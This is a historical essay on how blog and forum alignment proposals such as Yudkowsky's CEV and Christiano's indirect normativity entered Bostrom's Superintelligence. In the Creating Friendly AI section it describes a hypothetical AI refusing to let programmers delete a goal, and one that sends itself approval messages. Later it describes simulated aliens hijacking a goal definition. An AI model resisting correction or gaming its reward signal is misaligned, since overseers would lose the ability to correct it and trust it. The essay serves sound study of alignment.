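# How alignment proposals first published on blogs entered Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence (2014)

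## Where AI safety ideas were published before 2014

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is about what might happen if machines surpassed human beings in general intelligence, and how people could make sure that such machines pursued worthwhile goals. Work on giving an AI good goals is now called AI alignment. While Bostrom, a philosopher who was then a professor at Oxford, was writing the book, few university departments worked on the subject. Much of the existing work was published online, in blog posts, forum threads, and documents on the website of a small non-profit institute. Some of the proposals published there ended up in the book.

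*The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, presents the book's main achievement as bringing the discipline of analytic philosophy to "a messy corpus of ideas" from the edges of academic life. According to the profile, Bostrom was not aiming for deep originality. To work out who originated each idea, one has to know who was writing about AI safety and where.

### The core network and its websites

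The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) were at the centre of early AI safety research. The Singularity Institute grew from 2000 around the self-taught researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Bostrom founded FHI at Oxford in 2005 and directed it until it closed in 2024. Researchers at the two institutes wrote papers together and read the same websites. They and the regular writers on those sites formed a core network small enough for its members to debate many questions in person.

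Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human reasoning that began in 2006, was the first of these sites to matter. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky were its main writers, and FHI sponsored it. In 2009 Yudkowsky's posts moved to a new site, LessWrong, where anyone could open an account to post, comment, and vote other people's posts up or down. Several members also kept their own blogs, of which Ordinary Ideas, by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, matters most for Bostrom's book.

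An idea could reach readers by four routes, which differed in who could block or change a text before publication.

Personal blogs suited unfinished work because posts did not need a referee's approval. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012), published on the blog Ordinary Ideas, proposed that an AI's goal be whatever a modelled person would conclude after very long reflection. Christiano said at the outset that he did not think this an adequate solution, an admission that a journal referee would have had trouble accepting. He published the proposal because it was, as far as he knew, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results.

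LessWrong posts had no editor, but readers replied to them, often within hours. Authors posted drafts as well as finished essays.

The Singularity Institute also issued documents on its website under its own name, including Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) and *Coherent extrapolated volition* (2004). *Coherent extrapolated volition* proposes that an AI do what humanity would agree on wanting if it knew more and had thought longer. Readers cited these documents like papers, which they resemble, although no outside referee had approved them. They need to be distinguished from blog posts when tracing the sources of Bostrom's book, because he treats the 2004 proposal as the main prototype of its kind.

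Referees reviewed papers in journals, conference proceedings and edited volumes. Two examples are Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value*, which he presented at a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence, and Yudkowsky's chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković.

*AI risk bibliography (draft)*, a reading list from 2012, shows how the network ranked these routes. Of its roughly eighty works, eight are documents that the Singularity Institute issued itself, and four are unpublished manuscripts that their authors had put online. Only one is labeled "blog", a 2010 post in which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel offered his own variant of Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal. The list includes no LessWrong posts, though its compiler shared it on LessWrong and asked readers there what was missing. This may be partly because he wanted only works with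 an extended analysis of AI risk. Still, the network already counted an institute's web documents as literature in 2012, but apparently not forum posts.

### Why not a journal?

Members of the network openly debated whether to publish in journals. In 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, who soon afterwards became the Singularity Institute's executive director, listed four reasons in the LessWrong post *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*. He wrote that texts on websites, including Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's preprints, seemed to have attracted more attention and done more good than comparable texts in journals. He added that journal articles required a lot of time, money and expertise, and that journals put up obstacles such as an aversion to novelty and biased reviewers. He also argued that it was easier to work with and influence academics who had already overcome those obstacles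 than to overcome them oneself.

Some of the people who replied were unconvinced. One pointed out that referees usually improve a decent paper, and that peer review keeps an author from misdescribing other people's positions or citing earlier work selectively. Another suggested a division of labour in which FHI would publish in journals and the Singularity Institute would not. A third noted that journal delays averaged well over a year.

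According to *Three new papers on AI risk*, a 2012 LessWrong post, the institute's research fellows and associates had only five peer-reviewed publications from 2000 to 2011, two of which were Yudkowsky's chapters in the volume that Bostrom co-edited. Eight more were due in 2012, but publishers' delays pushed four of them into 2013. By then Muehlhauser had changed his mind and defended writing papers, partly because busy academics use peer review to decide what to read, and partly because writing for referees forced the institute's authors to be clear. But most of the thinking still happened in conversation, in email and on mailing lists, and much of it was published late or not at all.

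Some work also appeared through more than one of these routes. In *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*, Muehlhauser posted parts of a book chapter to LessWrong after incorporating readers' comments on an earlier version. He did the same with another chapter in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, ‘The Singularity and Machine Ethics’*, and by the end of March 2012 his link led to a preprint. That chapter was still awaiting publication in 2013. Readers might therefore date its argument differently depending on whether they found it as a forum post, a web document or an academic chapter.

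### How the book divides the problem

Bostrom splits the task of giving an AI good goals into two questions and gives each a chapter. Chapter 12, "Acquiring values", covers how to get a chosen value into a machine. In chapter 13, "Choosing the criteria for choosing", he assumes that problem is solved and asks which value to put in.

The technical idea behind chapter 12 is the utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome. For each action, an agent that uses one multiplies every outcome's number by the outcome's probability given that action, then adds the results. It picks the action with the highest total. In symbols, the expected utility of an action *a* is the sum, over all possible worlds *w*, of P(*w* | *a*) × U(*w*). Suppose a medical AI assigns 10 to a patient's recovery, 4 to continued illness and 0 to death. A drug cures 80 per cent of patients and kills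 the rest; without it, they all stay ill. The drug scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, against 4 for doing nothing, so the AI prescribes it. If death counts as −50 instead, the drug scores 8 − 10 = −2 and the AI withholds it, although its medical knowledge is the same.

There are far too many possible worlds to write those numbers down one by one, so the programmer needs a formula. Bostrom uses happiness to show why writing one is hard. No programming language has "happiness" among its basic terms, and if the programmer defines it through other human concepts, such as enjoyment or flourishing, those must be defined too. The definition must ultimately consist of mathematical operations and addresses in a computer's memory. That might be feasible for a goal like calculating the digits of pi, but Bostrom thinks it is hopelessly out of reach for anything people care about.

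Bostrom calls the general difficulty of giving a machine human values the value-loading problem. The timing is awkward because a machine that is still unintelligent may be unable to represent a human value, while a superintelligent one may resist any attempt to change its goals.

Value learning is the technique in Bostrom's review that bears most closely on the blog proposals. He explains it with an example in which someone writes down a set of values, seals the paper in an envelope, and gives an AI the goal of realizing whatever the paper describes. The AI does not know the contents, but it can make good guesses from what it knows about people, and it has a reason to find out more. As it learns, its beliefs about the goal change, but the goal stays fixed. If the goal refers to the envelope as a physical object, the AI could open it and write in something easier to achieve, so the goal has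 to refer to the envelope's contents at a particular time.

Chapter 13 begins with doubt about our moral judgement. No ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. People in the past accepted slavery and watched torture for entertainment, and we have no good reason to think we are the first generation free of serious moral errors. Even someone sure that only pleasure matters would have to decide how to weigh its intensity against its duration, and whether two identical copies of a brain feel twice as much pleasure as one. If we fixed a superintelligence's final value now, we would lock in our moral mistakes.

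Bostrom proposes indirect normativity, which means giving the AI a process or condition that picks out the right values and leaving it to work out what they are. Similarly, someone writing a will could tell the executor to divide everything as the heirs would agree to if they had all the facts and a month to talk it over, instead of listing who gets each chair and spoon. This instruction is shorter and covers things the writer never thought of, but it depends entirely on how one defines "would agree".

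The two chapters overlap more than their titles suggest. Someone who defines an AI's goal as the outcome of a process has said something about which values the AI should have. If the definition is exact enough to write as mathematics, it is also an attempt to load those values into the AI. Christiano's proposal was of this kind, so it does not fit neatly into either chapter.

That proposal and several others also depend on whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. Bostrom describes three stages: scan a preserved brain slice by slice, have software reconstruct the network of neurons from the images, and run the network on a powerful computer. When he wrote, nobody had done this for any animal. Biologists had known since the mid-1980s how the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* connect, but they still did not know how strong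 each connection was, or which ones excite and which inhibit. Bostrom distinguishes high-fidelity emulations, which keep the original person's knowledge, skills and values, from distorted ones, which might do most of the same intellectual work but with dispositions that are no longer quite human. A distorted emulation might be good enough for a laboratory that wanted cheap researchers, but a scheme that defines what is good by a modelled person's conclusions needs a high-fidelity one.

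### A manuscript in circulation

Many of these terms were in use before the book came out. "Value-loading problem" appears in a footnote to Bostrom's article *The Superintelligent Will* (May 2012), which refers readers to Dewey's conference paper and to one that Yudkowsky gave at the same meeting. The article argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. Chapter 7 of the book later took the article's title. Bostrom put a preprint on his website before the journal issue appeared, and *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, discussed the article on 3 April 2012. The post described the article's subject as the core research topic of the Singularity Institute.

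The manuscript was still changing in those years. Oxford University Press once listed the forthcoming book with thirteen chapters, but the printed book has fifteen. The listing already included "Acquiring Values", but the next chapter was titled "Design Choices", and there was no chapter on a world with many competing superintelligences. The printed chapter 13 contains a list of design choices, so it may have grown out of the earlier chapter, though the table of contents alone is not enough to confirm this. In the week of the American release, MIRI called the book "eagerly awaited" in *Superintelligence reading group*, its invitation to read the book together on LessWrong.

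They had also begun to use the book's vocabulary before it was published. In a history of ideas about AI risk posted on LessWrong in 2012, Muehlhauser credited the phrase "perverse instantiation" to "Bostrom (forthcoming)". The phrase means that a machine fulfils the wording of its goal in a way that defeats the purpose. Muehlhauser applied it to a 1947 story in which robots ordered to protect people from harm take over every part of life and lobotomize anyone who objects. LessWrong got the phrase from Bostrom, although its appearance there two years before the book could suggest the reverse.

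Bostrom writes in the acknowledgments that the "membrane" around the writing was fairly permeable. Concepts from the manuscript entered a wider conversation, and he incorporated insights from outside. He says the influences are too many to document in full, but he thanks dozens of people for discussions, including Yudkowsky and Christiano.

Publication dates are weak evidence of who thought of something first. They show the latest time at which an idea can have originated, and in a group that worked out most of its ideas in open discussion, the idea may be years older. For example, Bostrom formally set out the orthogonality thesis in 2012, but on 6 December 1998 he was already arguing on the Extropians mailing list, an early gathering place for futurists, that an AI could be highly intelligent and have no motive to act morally. He was answering Yudkowsky, who thought it would be good to let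 a superintelligent AI choose its own morality. Yet Bostrom's 2012 account borrowed one of its illustrations from Yudkowsky, who had explained in his chapter for the volume Bostrom co-edited why the monsters on pulp magazine covers would not really desire human women.

Bostrom and Christiano explicitly credited each other, which is better evidence of influence than resemblance or date. Christiano opened his post of 21 April 2012, more than two years before *Superintelligence* appeared, by attributing the term "indirect normativity" to Bostrom. In the table that closes chapter 12 of the book, Bostrom names "Paul Christiano's construction" among the ideas worth exploring.

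## Indirect normativity before the blog proposals, 2001–2012

The method Bostrom calls indirect normativity existed before he named it. Yudkowsky described one version in 2001 and another in 2004, in documents the Singularity Institute published on its website. When Christiano published his own version in April 2012, members of the core network had been arguing about Yudkowsky's 2004 version for nearly eight years.

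### Creating Friendly AI

On 18 April 2001 Yudkowsky told a mailing list, in the message *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, that a first version of his text was circulating for comment. He had planned it as a small supplement to another paper, but it had grown to more than twice the length of the rest of that paper. The institute launched version 1.0 on 15 June.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) asks how programmers could correct an AI after giving it the wrong goals. Suppose the AI has three goals that it regards as correct by definition, and the programmers want to delete one. The AI predicts that it would stop pursuing that goal after the deletion. Judged by its current goals, that outcome is worse than keeping all three, so it refuses.

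Yudkowsky's remedy, external reference semantics, is to have the AI treat its goals as guesses about something outside itself, which he calls Friendliness. The AI believes that its programmers know more about Friendliness than it does, so it treats whatever they type as evidence. In one example, the AI starts out 90 per cent confident that an action is Friendly. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, the action is Friendly and the programmers say so in 72,000. In another 100, it is unFriendly and they approve it by mistake. Their approval therefore raises the AI's confidence to 72,000 / 72,100, or 99.86 per cent. They correctly object to an unFriendly action in 9,000 worlds and wrongly object to a Friendly one in 9, so an objection makes the AI 99.9 per cent sure that the action is unFriendly. If they say nothing, its confidence that the action is Friendly rises to 95.24 per cent, because programmers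 are more likely to comment on unFriendly actions than on Friendly ones.

The uncertainty also gives the AI a reason to keep listening to its programmers. If an action has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the AI's current description of Friendliness, and that description has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the action has only an 81 per cent chance of being Friendly. An AI that cut itself off from its programmers would lose the chance to improve its description.

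Yudkowsky warns that attaching probabilities to goals is not enough. If the probabilities simply rise whenever a certain message arrives, the AI's real goal may be to receive that message, which it could send to itself. Bostrom's sealed-envelope example raises the same problem.

Causal validity semantics extends the idea from the AI's goals to its whole design. The AI regards its code as the result of what its programmers were trying to do, and treats whatever went wrong along the way as an error to undo. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI typing the word "friendly". After it types *f* and *r*, some stray cause puts a *q* on the screen. Unless the AI has a specific reason to think "frqendly" is a better word, it deletes the *q* and continues with *i*. It would likewise correct a programmer's typing slip, a bug, or a badly conceived goal system, since all of these come between the programmers'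 intentions and the result. In a June 2002 mailing-list post, *Re: QUES: CFAI +*, Yudkowsky conceded that a practical example was "probably long overdue" and supplied an imaginary conversation between a programmer and an AI about programmers who are horrified by what they have built.

An AI that faithfully carried out one programmer's intentions would also reproduce that programmer's mistakes. Yudkowsky wanted the outcome to be the same whichever team built the machine, so he proposed overlaying the preferences of all human beings. Selfish preferences largely cancel out because each favours a different person, whereas altruistic ones agree and add up. He thought that an AI with this structure and enough information could handle any moral problem that a human being could, though he called the conclusion "very tentative".

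### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky later disowned much of his early thinking. In the blog post *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he wrote that the break came when he grasped the general notion of an optimization process, meaning anything that steers the world towards particular outcomes. He could not remember the year. He kept the plan of pointing the AI at something it would have to work out, along with the comparison to a laser, but in 2004 he described much more fully what the AI should look for.

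In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) illustrates volition with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, though the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A respects his decision but not his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the idea of volition to all of humanity and to much harder questions. Yudkowsky defines CEV in a single sentence, which he calls poetic and then explains phrase by phrase.

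"Knew more" covers the case of Fred and his boxes. "Thought faster" covers conclusions that people would reach if they had more time or were more intelligent. Someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see, after another week's thought, that three ropes and a teddy bear would be enough.

"Were more the people we wished we were" deals with conflicts inside one person. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he wants to protect others, but he actually hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his. With less hatred he would be horrified at his plan, so the AI leaves the murder out of his volition. "Had grown up farther together" means that the AI should model people as they would develop in one another's company, not in isolation. Yudkowsky hoped that this would capture the social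 pressures that make people kinder.

Two phrases concern disagreement. "Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" means that the AI should leave options open when the future depends on choices humanity has yet to make. "Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere" means that it should consider how strongly and consistently people want something, as well as how many people want it. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent.

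The definition ends by applying the method to itself. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" lets people's considered wishes determine which of their desires count. "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" allows the process to rewrite or replace itself. Yudkowsky therefore calls CEV an "initial dynamic". The programmers only have to make it good enough to find out from humanity what should come next, and the answer might not involve extrapolating anyone's wishes.

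To explain how an AI could find out what people would think under conditions that will never exist, Yudkowsky imagines operating on a detailed model of each mind by adding new knowledge, having the person think for a year, and seeing what they believe after growing up for fifty years. The AI only has to estimate what the result would be, not carry out the operations, which makes the content of its goal a question of fact. Christiano's 2012 proposal also defines a goal by the result of an imagined process and leaves the AI to work out that result.

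People often asked Yudkowsky what would happen if a model accurate enough to predict a person were itself a person. He replied that the AI might manage with statistical predictions about humanity as a whole. But he worried that a ban on conscious models could bias the extrapolation or stop it from starting, and he told readers to ask him again in a year.

### When the AI may act

The AI is supposed to act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere. Yudkowsky lists three things that weaken a wish. Spread is how unpredictable it is what a person would want. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone wants a banana only while they do not have one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Wishes cohere when many people strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and nobody strongly opposes them.

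The AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. When humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess. Yudkowsky accepted that there might be nothing that humanity wants in this sense, in which case the project should fail visibly and safely.

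He had second thoughts about these rules within two days of writing them, and left both in the published text. He worried that if every large change required broad agreement, humanity might never be able to replace the programmers' first attempt. So he now treated the detailed rules, which set how much agreement each kind of action needs, as only optional features of a world that people might like to live in. He kept the requirement that the AI not invent agreement where none exists.

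In the worst case, humanity agrees on something terrible. If 80 per cent of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility". A reader, Christian Rovner, was unhappy that the design did not rule it out, but Yudkowsky would not write a list of rights into the AI. He thought that programmers who did so would be taking over the world, and that if he wrote down ten rights he would get at least three wrong. To test his position, he asked what advice he would give al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a mistake. He would not want them to write in their own creed, and he concluded that the same restriction applied to him.

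He gave a separate reason for starting with humanity's collective wishes instead of each person's individual wishes. A collective process could decide to let everyone go their own way, but a system built on individual wishes could not decide to become anything else, so any mistake in its rules would be permanent.

Yudkowsky's main safeguard against a terrible outcome is the Last Judge, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who looks at the predicted outcome before the AI acts. The judge can approve or veto the outcome but cannot edit it. After a veto, the programmers may try another way of extrapolating, but Yudkowsky would allow them only about three attempts, because someone who tried sixteen would be picking the future they liked best.

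It is unclear whether such a judge would do more good than harm. Yudkowsky imagined showing the America of 2000 to Americans of 1800. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to that. He was certain that something about a good future would horrify people today, so a judge might veto it. He left later theory to settle whether the AI needed a judge. But when Rovner pressed him about coercion, he still relied on the judge for protection, so a great deal would depend on one person's reaction.

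### Yudkowsky's warnings

Yudkowsky discouraged readers from relying on the proposal, calling the essay "already obsolete" in its own pages and saying that in 2005 he might scrap CEV entirely. The essay described what he wanted an AI to do but gave no method for building one. In his view, the hard part was designing a goal system that would not wipe out humanity by accident, as an AI trained to make people smile might do by filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He thought that arguing about what humanity would want before someone had solved that problem was like planning the victory party before the battle.

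Yudkowsky also expected people to find arguing about CEV's output irresistible, so he required anyone who wanted to speculate about it on SL4, the mailing list where much of this discussion took place, to donate to the Singularity Institute. A donation of $10 bought 48 hours of speculation, $50 a month, $200 a year, and $1,000 a pass until the Singularity. Pointing out problems and discussing the technical side remained free.

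### How CEV spread on LessWrong

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a 2008 blog post that later moved to LessWrong with the rest of his writing, Yudkowsky restated his proposal for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) for a wider audience. The AI would combine the conclusions that all human beings might reach on reflection, find the new code with the most coherent support among them, and overwrite itself with that code. He rejected the charge that building such a machine amounted to declaring total war on the rest of humanity, pointing out that the programmers would not be imposing their personal values. A commenter under the post complained that Yudkowsky had marked CEV as slightly obsolete in 2004 and had reported no progress since.

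Other readers attacked the idea of a wiser self. One person might send a friend in search of wisdom to LessWrong, another might send the same friend to church, and someone would have to decide which made the friend wiser. Yudkowsky had given a partial answer in 2004. He proposed starting from the person's own present idea of wisdom, asking what they would count as wise if they knew more and thought faster, and then asking that improved person the same question. This avoids importing the programmers' idea of wisdom, but two people who start with very different ideas of it may still disagree at the end, which would leave CEV little to act on.

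Most newcomers probably read a shorter version of the proposal, LessWrong's wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. It keeps the phrases about knowing more, thinking faster, becoming better people and growing up together, and has the AI look for the desires that converge. In one version from the entry's revision history, the result supplies the AI's utility function. This simplifies the original, in which humanity might choose to replace the whole arrangement with something that has no utility function.

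### A place in academic philosophy

Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) connected CEV to philosophical work that Yudkowsky had not mentioned. Muehlhauser had posted a draft to LessWrong under an earlier title. The chapter was written for *Singularity Hypotheses*, an academic volume from Springer, so a scholar reluctant to cite an institute's website could cite it for CEV instead.

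Muehlhauser and Helm spend most of the chapter arguing that nobody can simply write down what people value. They imagine an all-powerful genie that will return in fifty years and enforce, exactly and forever, whatever moral theory it is given. If the theory is that pleasure is the only good, the genie fills the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating a single moment. People also cannot reliably report their own values. In one experiment, researchers asked men which of two women's faces they found more attractive and then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most did not notice and explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. One said he liked the woman's smile, although the woman he had chosen looked solemn.

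If current preferences are so unreliable, one can ask what people would prefer under better conditions. Philosophers including Richard Brandt, Peter Railton and David Lewis had been developing "ideal preference" or "full information" theories of value along these lines since at least 1979, and Muehlhauser and Helm present CEV as one of them. Yudkowsky, however, wrote in 2004 that he began thinking about such models after reading Greg Egan's science-fiction novel *Diaspora*. A later LessWrong page on extrapolated volition lists Railton, John Rawls, Nelson Goodman, John Harsanyi and Frank Jackson among the idea's closest academic antecedents.

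Muehlhauser and Helm argue that extrapolation leaves room for moral progress, which an AI with fixed present-day values would prevent. It might also remove contradictions within each person's values and bring different people's values closer together. If one man wants to worship Jesus and another wants to worship Allah, and both learn that neither exists, their desires may converge to some degree. Muehlhauser and Helm also hope that extrapolated values will be simpler than present ones and so easier to give to a machine, but they offer no evidence that reflection generally makes people's values simpler.

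They acknowledge unsolved questions, including whose values to extrapolate, how far those values would converge, and whether an AI could run the process without doing unacceptable harm. They single out the phrase "grown up farther together" as especially vulnerable. That phrase also takes CEV furthest beyond a theory of what is good for one person, because it requires the AI to predict how billions of people would change one another.

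In "Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics" (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm suggested studying how the brain makes choices. Some of its systems repeat whatever worked before, while others plan ahead, and people's inconsistent choices may come from competition between them. If the planning system turned out to be more consistent, researchers might be able to extract a utility function from it and extrapolate from that. The proposal was a research programme without a working method, but it gave psychologists and economists a way to work on a problem that had been discussed mainly on a mailing list.

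### Where the name came from

Muehlhauser and Helm call the approach "value extrapolation". The earliest firmly dated use of "indirect normativity" that can be traced is in Christiano's post of 21 April 2012, in which he attributes the term to Bostrom and offers to formalize the idea. The Effective Altruism Forum's user-created entry *Indirect normativity* lists nothing earlier, citing only Christiano's post, a 2013 post by Yudkowsky and Bostrom's book.

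In the abstract of *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom was already considering what superintelligence would mean for ethics if ethics is "a cognitive pursuit", a matter of thinking well. This is close to the reasoning behind indirect normativity, which leaves difficult moral reasoning to something better at it, but the abstract does not name the idea or give a procedure for it. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015) also lists an invited talk, *Superintelligence: The Control Problem*, at Balliol College, Oxford, on 26 October 2011. The subject is relevant, but the title alone does not show whether the speaker used the term "indirect normativity".

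The wording of Christiano's post is better evidence, because he uses the present tense and treats the term as Bostrom's established usage. Bostrom must therefore have been using it by April 2012. Christiano most likely got the term from the manuscript or from Bostrom himself.

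## Christiano's 2012 proposal: a goal defined by simulated deliberation

Christiano wrote most of his April 2012 post while visiting FHI, which probably explains how he knew Bostrom's term. He shared it on LessWrong because a user called cousin_it asked him to. There he described it as a sketch of what "value extrapolation", Muehlhauser and Helm's name for the approach, might look like if defined precisely.

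Christiano also gave LessWrong readers a practical reason for the attempt. He thought it would be good to have some philosophical insight before defining what is valuable, but that humanity might face a catastrophe before it got any. He preferred to spend the available effort on avoiding death and to leave as much of the philosophy as possible to a person with more time, who in his proposal exists only inside a mathematical definition.

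Christiano's standard was that the result should be "not terrible" when an AI pursues the goal "without any caveats or restrictions". Simpler goals such as making people smile fail even this low standard, and programmers who try to fix them by adding exceptions have to think of every exception in advance. Christiano did not want anyone to run an AI with his goal either. He thought its precision was useful because critics could point to the exact step that would fail, which is hard to do with a phrase like "if we knew more".

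### The five steps

The construction starts with one particular person and ends with a number. Everything in between has to be exact enough to write as mathematics.

The programmers first record a large amount of data about the person. A computer stores the record as a long string of ones and zeros.

The programmers then define a model of her as the shortest program that reproduces the record. They do not need a working brain emulation, because they do not have to possess the model, only a description that picks it out from all possible programs.

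The proposal then defines an environment for the modelled person, a safe place to think that contains a computer with unlimited speed and memory. Nobody has to build this environment, because it is a second mathematical definition, which specifies what the program receives as input and what happens to its output.

In this environment the person deliberates for as long as she needs. She can work through arguments and use the computer to simulate anything she wants to know about. LessWrong readers who discussed the proposal thought she might also create improved human minds or a trustworthy AI to help her.

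Finally she produces an output, and the real AI's goal is to make that output as high as possible.

The programmers never have to settle what is good. They leave puzzles like Bostrom's about duplicate brains to the modelled person, who has all the time she wants to think about them. Because Christiano relies on a single mind rather than on humanity as a whole, as CEV does, he needs no rule for combining the wishes of people who disagree. But the outcome depends heavily on whom the programmers choose.

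### How the shortest program comes to be a model of a person

A simplified case shows the reasoning for expecting the shortest program that reproduces a record to resemble the person who produced it. Suppose the record consists of her answers to N yes-or-no questions, and each answer takes one bit to store.

One program that reproduces the record is a lookup table of the N answers. It is about N bits long, so it grows with every question. Another is a model of the person, which works out each answer from the question. Its length is fixed at L bits, however many questions she answers. The comparison below sets L to a million, which is far too small for a real person but makes the arithmetic easy.

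| Recorded answers (N) | Length of lookup table | Length of model | Shorter program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 200,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | Lookup table |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | Neither |
| 5,000,000 | 5,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | Model |

The model is preferred to the lookup table once N exceeds L. This matters because the later steps consist entirely of questions the person was never asked. A model of her can answer them, but a lookup table contains only her answers to the first N.

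Real people are less predictable than this. If the model gets only nine answers in ten right, the program also needs a list of corrections, and the most compact list takes about 0.47 bits per answer. The total is then L + 0.47N, which is less than N once N exceeds about 1.9 times L, so using the model still makes the program shorter but requires nearly twice as much data.

Collecting enough data could be a practical obstacle. A human brain has very roughly a hundred trillion connections between neurons. If the model had to store ten bits for each, L would be 10^15, and a person who answered one question every second would need about 32 million years to supply enough answers. The record would therefore need much richer data than answers, such as detailed measurements of her brain. An instrument that captured a billion informative bits per second could collect enough in twelve days. Less data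 would be needed if the same brain could be described more briefly, which might be possible.

### Programs that fit the record and are not the person

Many other programs also reproduce the record. One of them gives the same answers as the model to the five million recorded questions and then answers "yes" to everything. Checking it against the record would not expose the difference. But it must contain the whole model, the number five million, which takes 23 bits to write, and an instruction to switch, so it is slightly longer than the model alone. The preference for short programs therefore rules out arbitrary departures from the person's behaviour, but only by a small margin.

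Some rivals simulate the world around the person instead of starting from a model of the person. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a later LessWrong post named after a prediction rule that favours short programs, compares several programs that predict what a particular human being will type. One simulates part of the Earth, another the whole Earth, and another the entire universe, in which it then finds the person. The program for the entire universe is probably shorter than the one for the Earth, because the universe began in a simpler state. It needs some extra bits to locate the person, but its enormous running time does not count against it. Under this rule, a program that repeats a step 10^100 times may even be simpler than one that repeats it some arbitrary smaller number of times, because 10^100 is easier to write down.

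A program that simulates the universe would reproduce the person's answers correctly, but it would be hard to use in the next step, where Christiano's definition moves her from her surroundings to an environment with an unlimited computer. If the program describes physics and then reads her answers from a particular place, no part of it represents only the person, and it is unclear how to give her a different environment.

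The more dangerous rival program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours, and outputs what the human types in their simulation. If these inhabitants work out that someone in our universe is using the shortest program to define an AI's goal, they can answer every recorded question correctly and then, when the deliberation begins, output whatever serves their own aims.

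Unlike the program that switches to "yes", this one needs no extra bits for the change of behaviour, because the inhabitants' motives follow from the laws and starting conditions of their universe, which the program already contains. If it takes 600,000 bits to specify that universe and the place where the output appears, the program is 400,000 bits shorter than the million-bit model of the person. Recording more data does not help, because both programs fit every additional answer without getting longer, so the difference is the same for any N.

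Christiano knew of this kind of danger four months before he published the proposal. In *Hazards for formal specifications*, posted on Ordinary Ideas on 15 December 2011, he discussed attempts to define a human being through the shortest program that reproduces the person's behaviour (Christiano, 2011). He warned that in a deterministic universe with a short description, the best specification of a person would mostly describe the universe and reveal little about the person. He also considered a powerful agent that simulates the person. Such an agent could work out what she would say, and if it could alter her surroundings, it could control the results of the experiment without her noticing. So when Christiano called the proposal inadequate, he already knew of a serious fault in a method it used.

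It is unclear how likely the fault is to matter. Nobody has measured the length of the shortest program for a universe with meddling inhabitants, or for a human being, so the 400,000-bit gap above is only an illustration. The comparison also depends on the programming language. Changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. A large enough record outweighs that addition when the alternative is a lookup table, which grows with the record, but when the alternative is another universe, both lengths are fixed and a change of language could reverse which program is shorter.

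The programmers could also change how they measure a program's simplicity. Counting running time as well as length would penalize a program that simulates a universe to predict one person, but it might favour a crude, fast imitation of her instead. In 2011 Christiano thought that changing the measure of complexity or the model of computation might remove some of the hazards but was unlikely to remove all of them.

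A later critic told Christiano that the problem could affect any realistic AI, not only unusual designs that search for short programs. A realistic AI has to predict a world far too complicated to copy inside itself, so it has to reason about that world abstractly. If it finds a good argument that some alien superintelligence has strong reasons to simulate beings like it, it may rationally conclude that it is probably in such a simulation and act accordingly. If the critic is right, dropping the shortest-program step would protect the definition of the person but might leave the AI itself open to the same influence.

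### Pursuing a goal that nobody can compute

No real computer could run the deliberation. In it, a model of a human mind uses an imaginary machine, possibly for an immense length of time, and nobody has found such a model. Christiano later said he had been aiming for code that would produce the right value if someone ran it for long enough.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post by a reader of Bostrom's book, compares Christiano's proposal to defining *n* as the number of primes below 2^(2^100). This definition gives *n* exactly one correct value, even though the upper limit has about 4 × 10^29 digits and nobody will ever count the primes one by one. People could still bet sensibly on *n* without learning its exact value. They know that it is greater than a trillion, and the standard estimate for the density of primes implies that roughly one number in 9 × 10^29 near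 the limit is prime.

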